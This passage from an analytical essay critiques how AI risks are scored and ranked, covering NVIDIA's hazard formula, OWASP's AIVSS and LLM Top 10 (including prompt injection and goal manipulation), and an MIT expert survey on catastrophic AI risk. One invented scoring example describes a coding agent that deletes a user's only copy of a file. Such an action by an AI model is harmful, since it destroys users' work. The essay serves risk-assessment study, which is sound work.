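Some researchers have responded to the critics by making the ratings less precise. Alshehhi, Cheaitou and Rashid (2023), in *Fuzzy Failure Modes Effect and Criticality Analysis of the Procurement Process*, ranked 11 risks that public bodies in the United Arab Emirates face when they buy AI systems. They drew up the list from published research and 40 interviews, averaged the ratings of 15 experts, and calculated an ordinary risk priority number and a fuzzy one.

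| Risk | Ordinary number (rank) | Fuzzy number (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 343 (1) | 700 (1) |
| Integration with other systems | 239 (2) | 600 (2) |
| Ethical | 228 (3) | 578 (4) |
| System malfunction | 214 (4) | 589 (3) |
| Legal | 203 (5) | 531 (7) |
| Miscommunication | 202 (6) | 569 (5) |
| Skills | 173 (7) | 511 (9) |
| Vendor | 168 (8) | 532 (6) |
| Financial | 165 (9) | 522 (8) |
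| Time frame | 165 (9) | 500 (10) |
| Environmental | 144 (11) | 500 (10) |

In the fuzzy version, a rating such as 5.3 can belong partly to one level and partly to the next. A set of 1,000 if-then rules, one for each combination of levels, then converts the ratings into a risk class. Alshehhi and colleagues based these rules on the same multiplication, so the fuzzy version has the original problem and requires more choices, though they consider its results more realistic. In their worked example, ratings of 10, 6 and 6 multiply to 360. They put this in class 9 in one passage and class 7 in another, while their table of classes would place it between 3 and 4.

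Privacy ranked first under both methods, which is believable because it had the highest average ratings for both occurrence and severity. Lower down, legal risk fell two places and vendor risk rose two, even though the experts' answers hadn't changed. To validate the fuzzy ranking, the researchers showed it to a focus group, where most of the experts agreed with it. This is a weak test because people may accept any sensible-looking list. Asking the group to rank the risks before seeing the results would have been more informative.

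The ratings on the study's occurrence scale are also not proportional to the probabilities they represent. Level 4 is a probability of 1 in 2,000 and level 8 is 1 in 20, so moving from level 4 to level 8 doubles the risk priority number but makes the probability 100 times as high.

### Whether relative levels are more reliable

NVIDIA does not claim that its scores are exact. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact quantity of any one risk offers little insight because people perceive risk differently. They consider the "relative perceived risk level" across models and types of risk far more valuable.

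This is a good reason not to read a score of 20 as twice the risk of a score of 10. But it doesn't help with hazards X and Y, where the choice of numbers determined which one ranked higher. The order of two hazards is secure only when one dominates the other, meaning that none of its ratings is lower and at least one is higher. The dominant hazard then ranks higher under any numbering that keeps the rating levels in order. Of the 52,326 possible pairs of different rating combinations, 12,636 (24%) meet this condition. In every other pair, either hazard can rank first, depending on the numbering. Some of those numberings would be extreme, and real hazards are not spread evenly across the combinations, so 24% is only a rough guide.

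Comparing the same hazard before and after a control is safer than comparing different hazards. If the control lowers some ratings and raises none, the score falls whatever numbers are assigned to the rating levels, provided higher levels get higher numbers. NVIDIA's template can therefore show that three controls reduce the danger of disinformation, but not that they reduce it by nine-tenths.

Radiotherapy researchers have developed a more careful version of this defence. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking proton therapy plans for cancer patients. They scored 44 possible failures with no checks and then with each method. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and a second dose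 calculation by 8.5%.

Emert and colleagues accept the main criticisms of risk priority numbers, including that multiplying ordinal ratings lacks formal validity. They still use the numbers to compare methods within one workflow and one set of rating rules, and they advise drawing conclusions from broad patterns rather than the ranks of individual failures. They call the approach "algebraically rigorous but measurement-theoretically conditional".

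Even a comparison of controls can depend on the numbers assigned to each level in NVIDIA's formula. Suppose a hazard has a high probability, a latent fault and uniform predictability. A filter that lowers the probability from high to medium cuts the score by 25%. Monitoring that changes the fault from latent to hard to detect cuts it by 33%, because the sum in the last bracket falls from 3 to 2. If the levels in that bracket were numbered 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0.5, 1 and 2, the sum would fall from 5 to 4, a cut of 20%, and the filter would reduce the score more. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% in the radiotherapy study might also depend on the numbers chosen. Recalculating the totals with a second set of numbers would test this.

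### No count of the people harmed

NVIDIA's severity factor covers how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins, but not how many people it affects or how badly.

Suppose a coding agent often deletes a user's only copy of a file. The loss is permanent, instantaneous, easily detectable and localised, so it scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 16. Suppose also that a model has a very low probability of helping someone to release a nerve agent in a city. If this hazard is permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect and random, it scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 12, which ranks it below the deleted file. Multiplying each score by another rating, from 1 to 4, for the number of people harmed would give 16 for the file and 48 for the attack. These ratings are invented, and NVIDIA has not published a ranking with this error.

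Other parts of the framework partly make up for the omission. It requires more scrutiny for models used in healthcare or defence than for those used in shops. It also names four hazards that need special attention in frontier models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and "at-scale discrimination". But an engineer scoring discrimination would have nowhere to record its scale. The framework does include the term "localised", but lists it under predictability rather than as a limit on how far a harm spreads.

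Discrimination and manipulation may also score lower because they build up slowly. A permanent harm gets 4 for severity if it is instantaneous and 2.5 if it is gradual. Gradual harm gives people more time to respond, which justifies some reduction, but it can also mean that a system treats thousands of people unfairly before anybody acts.

The UAE study's severity scale has a different problem. It describes the effects of failing equipment, such as a system that needs repair or has lost its primary function, along with injury and property damage, but the experts had to use it to rate privacy breaches and ethical harm. Trying different numbers for the existing levels would not reveal that the scale has no levels for these harms.

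### The highest of three ratings

Before scoring individual hazards, NVIDIA assigns each model to one of five categories. Assessors rate the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes its category. A model with no autonomy that detects objects in a shop is in category 1. A similar model that detects surgical instruments is in category 3, because healthcare is rated 3. A model that acts as an agent without user approval is in category 5, whatever its use. Category 5 models need approval from an independent committee, and category 4 models need it from the head of a business unit.

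This rule is non-compensatory and uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering all three scales in the same way would leave every model in the same category. But it assumes the scales are comparable, for example that a 3 for healthcare is as serious as a 3 for the ability to discover molecules.

The rule discards a lot of information. A model rated 3, 1 and 1 gets the same category as one rated 3 throughout, and a fully autonomous stock counter gets the same category as a frontier model. When the rule is used to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, such errors usually lead to an unnecessary review. The rule would be much less useful for ranking hazards, because about 85% of the possible combinations of NVIDIA's five hazard ratings include at least one top rating and would tie for first place.

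### An outside evaluation

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. NVIDIA's framework scored 16% overall, just below the median of 18%, and 11% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues call NVIDIA's scoring system "sophisticated" but find no apparent connection between the scores and scenarios of how harm would occur. They also object that the template doesn't explain how the risk falls from 49 to 5 or why a remaining risk of 5 is acceptable.

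Their criteria test whether a framework describes a process, but not, as they acknowledge, whether the process is well designed. NVIDIA's low marks therefore do not assess its arithmetic. Its 16% is also a weighted average of graded judgements and has some of the same drawbacks as NVIDIA's own hazard score. The AI company xAI also received 16%, but it did better than NVIDIA on risk analysis and evaluation (21% against 11%) and worse on risk treatment (5% against 14%).

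Stelling and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could easily set a maximum for the scores that remain after controls, if it could justify the number. Like the ranking, the result would depend on how the levels are numbered. A limit of 18 would accept hazard Y at 16 and reject hazard X at 20. With the levels renumbered 1, 2 and 3, any limit between 48 and 64 would accept X and reject Y. Emert and colleagues conclude that fixed limits on risk priority numbers are generally not defensible. Stelling and colleagues would prefer a limit stated as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. To apply such a limit, NVIDIA would have to estimate how much harm each hazard could do.

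## OWASP's scores and top-ten list for AI security risks

NVIDIA wrote its own formula, but security teams in many companies already share the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the technical severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has extended this score to AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 of the resulting AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP also publishes a top-ten list of security risks for applications built on language models, and the 2026 edition is the first to combine practitioners' votes with incident data.

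### From a CVSS score to an AIVSS score

AIVSS starts from the flaw's base score under CVSS 4.0. To get that score, an assessor rates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly an attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of others connected to it. A calculator converts these ratings into the base score.

The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, giving 0 if a characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present. The ratings in the last column are for an invented coding agent.

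| Factor | What earns a 1 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive autonomous decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guards | 0.5 |
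| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Takes part in complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or generate and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 5.0. Two formulas turn this sum into a score:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

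AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it (the default) and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1 if defences are weak or absent (the default), 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose the coding agent has a flaw with a base score of 7.5. With the default values, the uplift is 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.21 and the final score is 8.7, which is "High" (7.0 to 8.9) but below "Critical" (9.0 and above). Partial defences would lower the score to 7.2, which is still High, and strong ones would lower it to 5.8, which is "Medium" (4.0 to 6.9). Strong defences multiply the score by 0.67, so a flaw with strong defences can't score above 6.7 or be rated High, whatever the agent controls. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans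 to adjust it as users report how well their defences work.

The formula adds part of the gap between a flaw's base score and 10, so the mildest flaws gain the most. It does not multiply the base score, although OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. The coding agent would add 0.3 points to a flaw with a base score of 9.4 and 3.8 points to one with a base score of 2.1. A flaw with no impact, which CVSS gives a base score of 0, would score 4.9.

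One of OWASP's worked examples has a base score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1. Cutting the base score to zero would lower the AIVSS score only to 6.3. OWASP concludes that in such cases a team should restrict the agent rather than focus on the patch. This may often be good advice, but the formula would lead to the same advice for any mild flaw in a capable agent, whether or not the agent could do anything harmful with that flaw.

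### The warning about ordinal scales

OWASP warns users that AIVSS scores are not interval data, because a step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same change in real-world harm as a step from 9 to 10. It tells them to treat all scores within a band as equal and not to average scores across flaws.

The formula breaks the first of these rules by dividing the factor sum by ten, which averages ten ordinal ratings. It also subtracts the base score from 10, which assumes that distances on the CVSS scale have a meaning. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the previous CVSS version's formula lacked justification and misused ordinal ratings as numbers. For version 4.0, the CVSS designers sorted millions of possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and fitted the resulting order to the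 existing severity bands. This gives the order a better basis but does not make the distances between scores meaningful.

The choice of 0.5 for "partial" affects OWASP's own results. Its ten worked examples, one for each category of agent risk, all use the default multipliers.

| Risk | CVSS base score | Factor sum | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of several agents | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
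| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

If "partial" were worth 0.25, the three levels would stay in the same order, but cascading failures would score 9.1 and fall behind identity impersonation at 9.2. The critical-systems example would drop from 9.2 to 8.9, which would move it from Critical to High. Using the bands instead of exact scores therefore does not remove the problem, because the bands are cut-offs on the same scores.

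OWASP says its method can significantly reshuffle the order of flaws. In these ten examples, ties aside, it changes the order of only one pair, cascading failures and identity impersonation, and even that change disappears if "partial" is worth less than about 0.43. The severity bands change much more. CVSS puts three flaws in Critical, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High, so a team that followed the advice to treat scores within a band as equal would have seven flaws tied for first place. These are illustrations, and scores for a real list of flaws might be more spread out, especially if some agents had good defences.

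The scores also depend heavily on the scenario. Goal manipulation comes last in the table, although the contributors OWASP surveyed in December 2025 placed it among the three most severe risks. The worked example involves an assistant that only gives inaccurate answers, while the survey covered the whole category, including agents that control money or infrastructure. It would therefore be a mistake to enter the example's 7.1 in a risk register as the score for goal manipulation in general.

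### Counting one property several times

All ten factors have the same weight, so a property that raises three of them counts three times as much as a property that raises one. Autonomy and tool use are distinct, since an agent can have powerful tools and still need a person's approval for every action, but other definitions overlap. A full rating for context requires autonomous decisions, and a full rating for language requires prompts that directly drive tools. Under a literal reading, an agent without tools could not get a 1 for language, yet OWASP gives goal manipulation a 1 for language and a 0 for tools. Two careful assessors could therefore easily apply the definitions differently.

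Suppose the firm lets its coding agent release software to customers without approval. The autonomy rating rises from 0.5 to 1. An assessor might also raise the tools rating to 1 because the agent now controls the release system, and the context rating to 1 because live data from customers' systems now drives its autonomous decisions. The flaw with a base score of 7.5 scores 8.8 (High) if only autonomy rises, and 9.1 (Critical) if all three ratings rise.

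The factors also overlap with the CVSS score. OWASP tells assessors that the base score should include the harm to every system the agent can reach through its tools and its links with other agents. The factors for tools and multi-agent interaction then count much of that reach again. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems helps justify the highest CVSS ratings for harm to other systems, and the agent also gets a 1 on both factors. Guardrails can lower the score twice, first through the rating for non-determinism and then through the mitigation factor.

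Autonomy and powerful tools are more dangerous together than apart, so an agent with both should get more points, but this doesn't justify the sum, which ignores the interaction. Moving from limited to powerful tools adds half a point to the factor sum whether the agent acts alone or a person checks everything it does. Multiplying the two ratings would represent the interaction better, though it would bring back the problem of multiplying ordinal ratings, as in NVIDIA's score. A simpler precaution is to merge the factors that seem to overlap, recalculate, and see which flaws change band.

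### Votes and incidents in the 2026 top ten

The top-ten list uses fewer criteria than AIVSS. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes carry three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. ReversingLabs, another security company, gives the same split and attributes it to the project's leaders. OWASP's announcement (2026) does not state the weights, saying only that the project tested its community's expertise against thousands of real incidents.

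The project collected 7,714 incidents, and its classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to sort them by type.

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
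| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Practitioners ranked prompt injection, in which input makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend, first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the project attributes this gap to teams working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

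This is plausible, but it makes the ranking difficult to challenge, because a high count would also have supported first place. Another possibility is that the categories overlap. Prompt injection can cause the disclosure of sensitive information, which has its own entry. If the classifiers sorted some incidents by their effect, prompt injection would look rarer than it is. The project could test this by having people read a sample of disclosure incidents and count how many began with prompt injection.

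ReversingLabs reports that the vote counts for more than the data because the list is a consensus product and because one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The data gets a quarter of the weight, which is supposed to be enough to move a risk when the vote and the data differ widely, but too little to change most of the list.

Whether it has that effect depends on the ratings. Suppose, using invented figures, that risk X scores 0.8 on votes and 0.2 on incidents, while risk Y scores 0.6 on votes and 0.7 on incidents.

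| Weight on votes / incidents | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.650 | 0.625 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.620 | 0.630 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.500 | 0.650 |

X ranks above Y when votes get 75% of the weight, but falls below Y when they get less than about 71%. Few people could explain why votes deserve 75% rather than 70%, so a careful analyst would report X and Y as too close to rank. Publishing the list at several weights would show which of the ten positions are equally sensitive to the weighting.

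### What a weight of 75% means

The 71% in this example also depends on how the analyst converts incidents into ratings. Suppose X had 200 incidents, Y had 700 and the most common risk had 1,000. Dividing by the largest count gives the ratings of 0.2 and 0.7 used above. An analyst could just as reasonably use each risk's share of all 6,639 classified incidents, which gives 0.03 for X and 0.11 for Y. With the same votes, incidents and 75/25 weights, X now leads by 0.61 to 0.48, and it stays ahead until the weight on votes falls below about 27%.

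Dyer's objection to AHP's weights applies here too, because the analyst has changed what one unit of the incident rating stands for. The gap between no incidents and 1,000 incidents is one full unit with the first method, which can add 0.25 to a score, but only 0.15 units with shares, which can add at most 0.04. Saying that votes count for three-quarters therefore means little unless people know each criterion's range. AIVSS gives opacity a tenth of the total weight, but all ten of OWASP's worked examples have a 1 for opacity, so opacity explains none of the differences between their factor sums.

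The project probably did not avoid this question by averaging ranks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents, so with votes weighted 75% and incidents 25%, its average rank would be at least 3.5. Invicti says that votes and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it ranked second on both, its average would be 2.0 and it would have come first. The published order would then require some other kind of rating, which would involve choosing a scale.

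When people set weights, they tend to overlook each criterion's range, the gap between its worst and best levels. A criterion should get more weight when its range widens. In an experiment published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber changed the criteria's ranges, and the participants adjusted their weights too little. The participants seem to have had a general idea of how important each criterion was, much as a practitioner might feel that expert opinion matters more than incident counts without asking how large the differences in either are.

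Swing weighting is the standard way to tie weights to stated ranges, as Dyer proposed. The analyst describes an imaginary risk that scores lowest on every criterion and asks people which single criterion, if raised to the top of its range, would increase their concern most. That change gets 100 points, and people rate the other changes against it. For the top ten, the analyst might ask whether a risk with no votes and no incidents would become more worrying if it received the highest vote of any candidate or if it caused 1,000 incidents.

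Suppose the panel gives the change in votes 100 points and the change in incidents 50. The weights are then 100/150 and 50/150, or 67% and 33%, and Y leads X by 0.633 to 0.600. If a new risk later has 2,000 incidents, the range for incidents doubles. A panel that values each incident equally would now give the change in incidents 100 points, so each weight would be 50%. The incident ratings of X and Y halve to 0.10 and 0.35, and Y still leads by 0.475 to 0.450, the same ratio as before.

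The same questions would test AIVSS's equal weights. A security team could ask whether letting an agent act without approval is worse than letting it keep long-term memory. Swing weighting questions include the range of each factor, though answering them takes more time than dividing the total by ten, and people can still answer carelessly.

### Simple scores and decision trees

Speed is the best argument for a simple score. A team with hundreds of flaws can quickly rate them with AIVSS in a format that other software can read, and developers, managers and auditors already know what "Critical" is supposed to mean. The top ten also gives people a shared vocabulary. OWASP says people downloaded the new edition more than 10,000 times in 48 hours. The exact order, such as whether misinformation is sixth or seventh, hardly matters to a company that intends to address all ten risks.

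Some evidence also supports equal weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that sums with equal weights often predict outcomes, such as students' grades, better than experts' unaided judgement does. Dawes could check the predictions against what happened. To test AIVSS in a similar way, researchers would check whether flaws with higher scores later cause more damage, and whether the ten factors predict that damage better than the CVSS score alone.

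Decision trees avoid the arithmetic. Spring and colleagues developed a decision-tree method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), as an alternative to prioritising by CVSS scores. In the version used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, analysts assess whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how far it would affect essential services and public well-being. Each combination of answers leads to one of four actions, from tracking the flaw to fixing it as soon as possible. As with the car industry's action-priority table, renumbering the answers does not change the result, but somebody has to choose the outcome for each combination.

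A decision tree can also represent how autonomy and tools interact. The first branch might depend on whether a person approves everything the agent does. If so, the flaw could wait for the next scheduled update. If not, the next branch would depend on whether the agent has high-authority tools, and if it does, the flaw would need an immediate fix.

Decision trees have to be limited to a few questions, because a tree that used all ten AIVSS factors, with three levels each, would have 59,049 combinations. Flaws that lead to the same action also remain tied. OWASP is developing an SSVC approach for AI agents, intended to complement AIVSS by turning severity bands into decisions. If the tree uses the band as an input, the score's problems will carry over to the decisions. The action for the coding agent's flaw could then depend on whether the assessor had raised one factor or three.

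## A survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

OWASP could compare its practitioners' votes with thousands of recorded incidents. No such record exists for harms like an AI-assisted pandemic, so a ranking that includes them has to rely mostly on expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues collected such opinions in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

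The experts assessed the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each rated only the risks in which they said they had expertise, about eight on average, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the question they answered. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific protections, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

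A rubric described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
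| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100bn to $10tn or more | Global democratic collapse |

This design avoids several of the flaws described in earlier sections. Experts don't compare risks in pairs, so there are no contradictory comparisons to repair and no upper limit of 9. Each risk's result depends only on its own ratings, so adding a 25th risk could not reorder the first 24 through arithmetic alone. Probabilities are also on a ratio scale, and an unsure expert can spread the points across levels instead of choosing one. Problems arise when someone reduces the five percentages to a single number.

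### Three rankings from one survey

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies each severity level's number, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), by its probability and adds the products. In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic, so its mean severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

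The table shows the five risks with the highest means under business as usual. The last column comes from a separate question, which asked every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most.

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Experts choosing it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 21.6% |
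| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Outside the top five |

False information ranks eighth at best by probability of catastrophe. The probability is about 17% for misaligned AI and 14% for governance failure, and the trade publication PPC Land gives 17% for environmental harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless lists the five risks with the highest mean severity as those with standout probabilities of catastrophe. The mistake is easy to make because the project uses both rankings. Its paper leads with mean severity, while MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts by the catastrophic percentage by default. That page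 also describes the figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", although it is the average number of points they gave that level.

The order changes again if protections improve. Under pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, while the probability from environmental harm falls only to 12%, the same as for dangerous capabilities and weapons.

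Ranking the risks by the experts' stated concerns gives a third order. Disinformation campaigns (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%) are in the top five, and overreliance on AI is eighth, but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that well-publicised risks outside people's own fields may have attracted votes, or that the experts care about things the rubric leaves out. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance, because the rubric has no column for loneliness or loss of skills. If so, the concern ranking includes information that the severity ranking lacks, and a manager would be wrong to discard it as less rigorous.

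### What an average severity level hides

Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3), and another is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. If the harm is physical, the first causes at most 99 casualties, while the second has an expected death toll of more than 500,000.

The severity levels are ordinal labels for amounts of harm that increase steeply. In the financial column, the lower limit rises a hundredfold from level 2 to level 3, a hundredfold again to level 4, and a thousandfold to level 5. One percentage point of probability on "catastrophic" adds at least $1 billion to the expected loss, while one on "severe" adds at most $100 million. But they add 0.05 and 0.04 to the mean severity, so the mean is closer to an average of orders of magnitude than to an average of harm.

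This explains how false information made the top five. Without the catastrophic level, its mean is about 3.21, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. Experts expect it to cause more mid-scale harm but less catastrophic harm, and averaging lets the first make up for the second. If "catastrophic" counted as 10 instead of 5, the scores would be about 4.57 for dangerous capabilities, 4.54 for weapons, 4.37 for power centralisation, 4.32 for competitive dynamics and 4.08 for false information. Power centralisation would pass competitive dynamics, and the gap between first and fifth would grow from 0.05 to about 0.49.

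The mean has some merit, because a ranking by expected loss would depend almost entirely on the catastrophic probabilities, the part of the survey that experts can least easily check against experience. But ranking by catastrophic probability has a similar weakness within the top level, which runs from a million deaths to a threat to all of humanity. A 20% chance of a million deaths means 200,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance of a billion means ten million. For decisions about the worst outcomes, the experts would have to divide the top level further.

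### Near ties

The five means are within 0.05 of each other. False information would have tied for first place if the experts had moved five of their 100 points for it up by one level. With 120 raters for dangerous capabilities and 71 for false information, a gap of 0.05 would be distinguishable from chance only if the experts' individual means had a standard deviation below about 0.17 levels. Such a small spread is unlikely, since Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the catastrophic level.

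The catastrophic probabilities separate the risks a little better. All five intervals in the table overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%, but risks with overlapping intervals can still differ. If we treat the panels as independent, the 8.7-point gap between dangerous capabilities and false information has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15 points, so it probably reflects a real difference in expert opinion. The 0.5-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons has an interval of about −7 to 8 points, so a second survey of similar experts could easily put weapons first.

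A fairer report would give each risk a range of ranks. The study's data are public, so anyone could draw thousands of new panels at random from the surveyed experts, rank the risks each time, and count how often each risk reaches the top five.

### What a death is worth in dollars

The rubric sets the threshold for the same level at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. Governments use much higher figures. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life (the prevention of one expected death) at $13.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2023. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to $13.2 trillion, and $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths, which would be classed as severe under the rubric. Such values rise with income, so a worldwide figure would be lower, but it would have to be 132 times lower to match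 the rubric.

The implied price of a casualty also changes along the scale. The lower limits of level 3 are one casualty and $1 million, which implies $1 million per casualty, ten times the price at level 5. Political harms are even harder to place on the scale. An authoritarian takeover is at level 4, along with a financial loss of $100 million.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They needed a common scale to compare 24 different risks, adapted theirs from two existing ones, and think a better one would require its own Delphi study. Their approach is reasonable, but the way the levels combine creates a larger problem than imprecision. MIT FutureTech says experts were to use the highest level when a risk could cause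 several kinds of harm. A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output, therefore makes a risk catastrophic even if nobody dies.

So the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the probability of at least one outcome on a mixed list, and the survey does not show how much of that probability comes from outcomes with mass death. Axios describes it as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". The researchers would have to ask about deaths separately to learn the probability of a million deaths.

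Experts could also assign different severity levels to the same event. A widespread misinformation campaign is minor in the democratic-norms column, but nationwide disinformation is an example of severe harm in the column for toxic or malicious content. Under the highest-level rule, the event is rated "severe", provided the expert checks both columns. One expert wrote that they chose the democratic-norms column because it seemed the most relevant.

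### Losses with no level

The scale has no level for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Six pilot participants thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophe, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't extend "severe" to meet it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap for financial loss and say a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring. The property-damage column has the same gap. An expert who saw a 20% chance of a $50 billion loss would have had to round up or down, and that choice would change their probability of a catastrophic outcome by 20 percentage points.

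It is also unclear whether a loss should be a single event or a five-year total. One expert, commenting on false information, counted existing scams as well above "the catastrophic $20B level". The rubric has no such level, but $20 billion a year for five years comes to $100 billion, so this expert was probably adding up the years. Someone who pictured one disaster would have given a much lower probability. (Scams also have their own entry among the 24 risks.)

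Another expert asked whether to count all harm from AI or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. A third, quoted by PPC Land, called the question about unemployment "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already occurred, and pointed out that a year without work for 200 graphic designers would cost more than $1 million even if society gained overall. Different readings of the question add noise to every average. They could also bias the ranking if experts tend to estimate total harm for familiar risks like fraud but the harm from a single event for unfamiliar ones.

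### Overlapping risks and separate panels

Two of the top three risks overlap substantially. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is about people deliberately using AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" is about what AI systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, although their supplement describes the categories as designed to be mutually exclusive. A merged entry would have a probability of about 21.5% if the two risks described exactly the same catastrophes, and 42.5% if they never overlapped. Merging them would free a place in the top five.

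Competitive dynamics overlaps with other risks in a different way, by helping to cause them. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race between companies leads to the release of an unsafe model that somebody uses in an attack, the same deaths could count under three headings. Listing the race separately can still make sense, because slowing it might prevent several kinds of harm. But the 16.6% for competitive dynamics should not be ranked against the probabilities of the harms it causes as if they were separate dangers.

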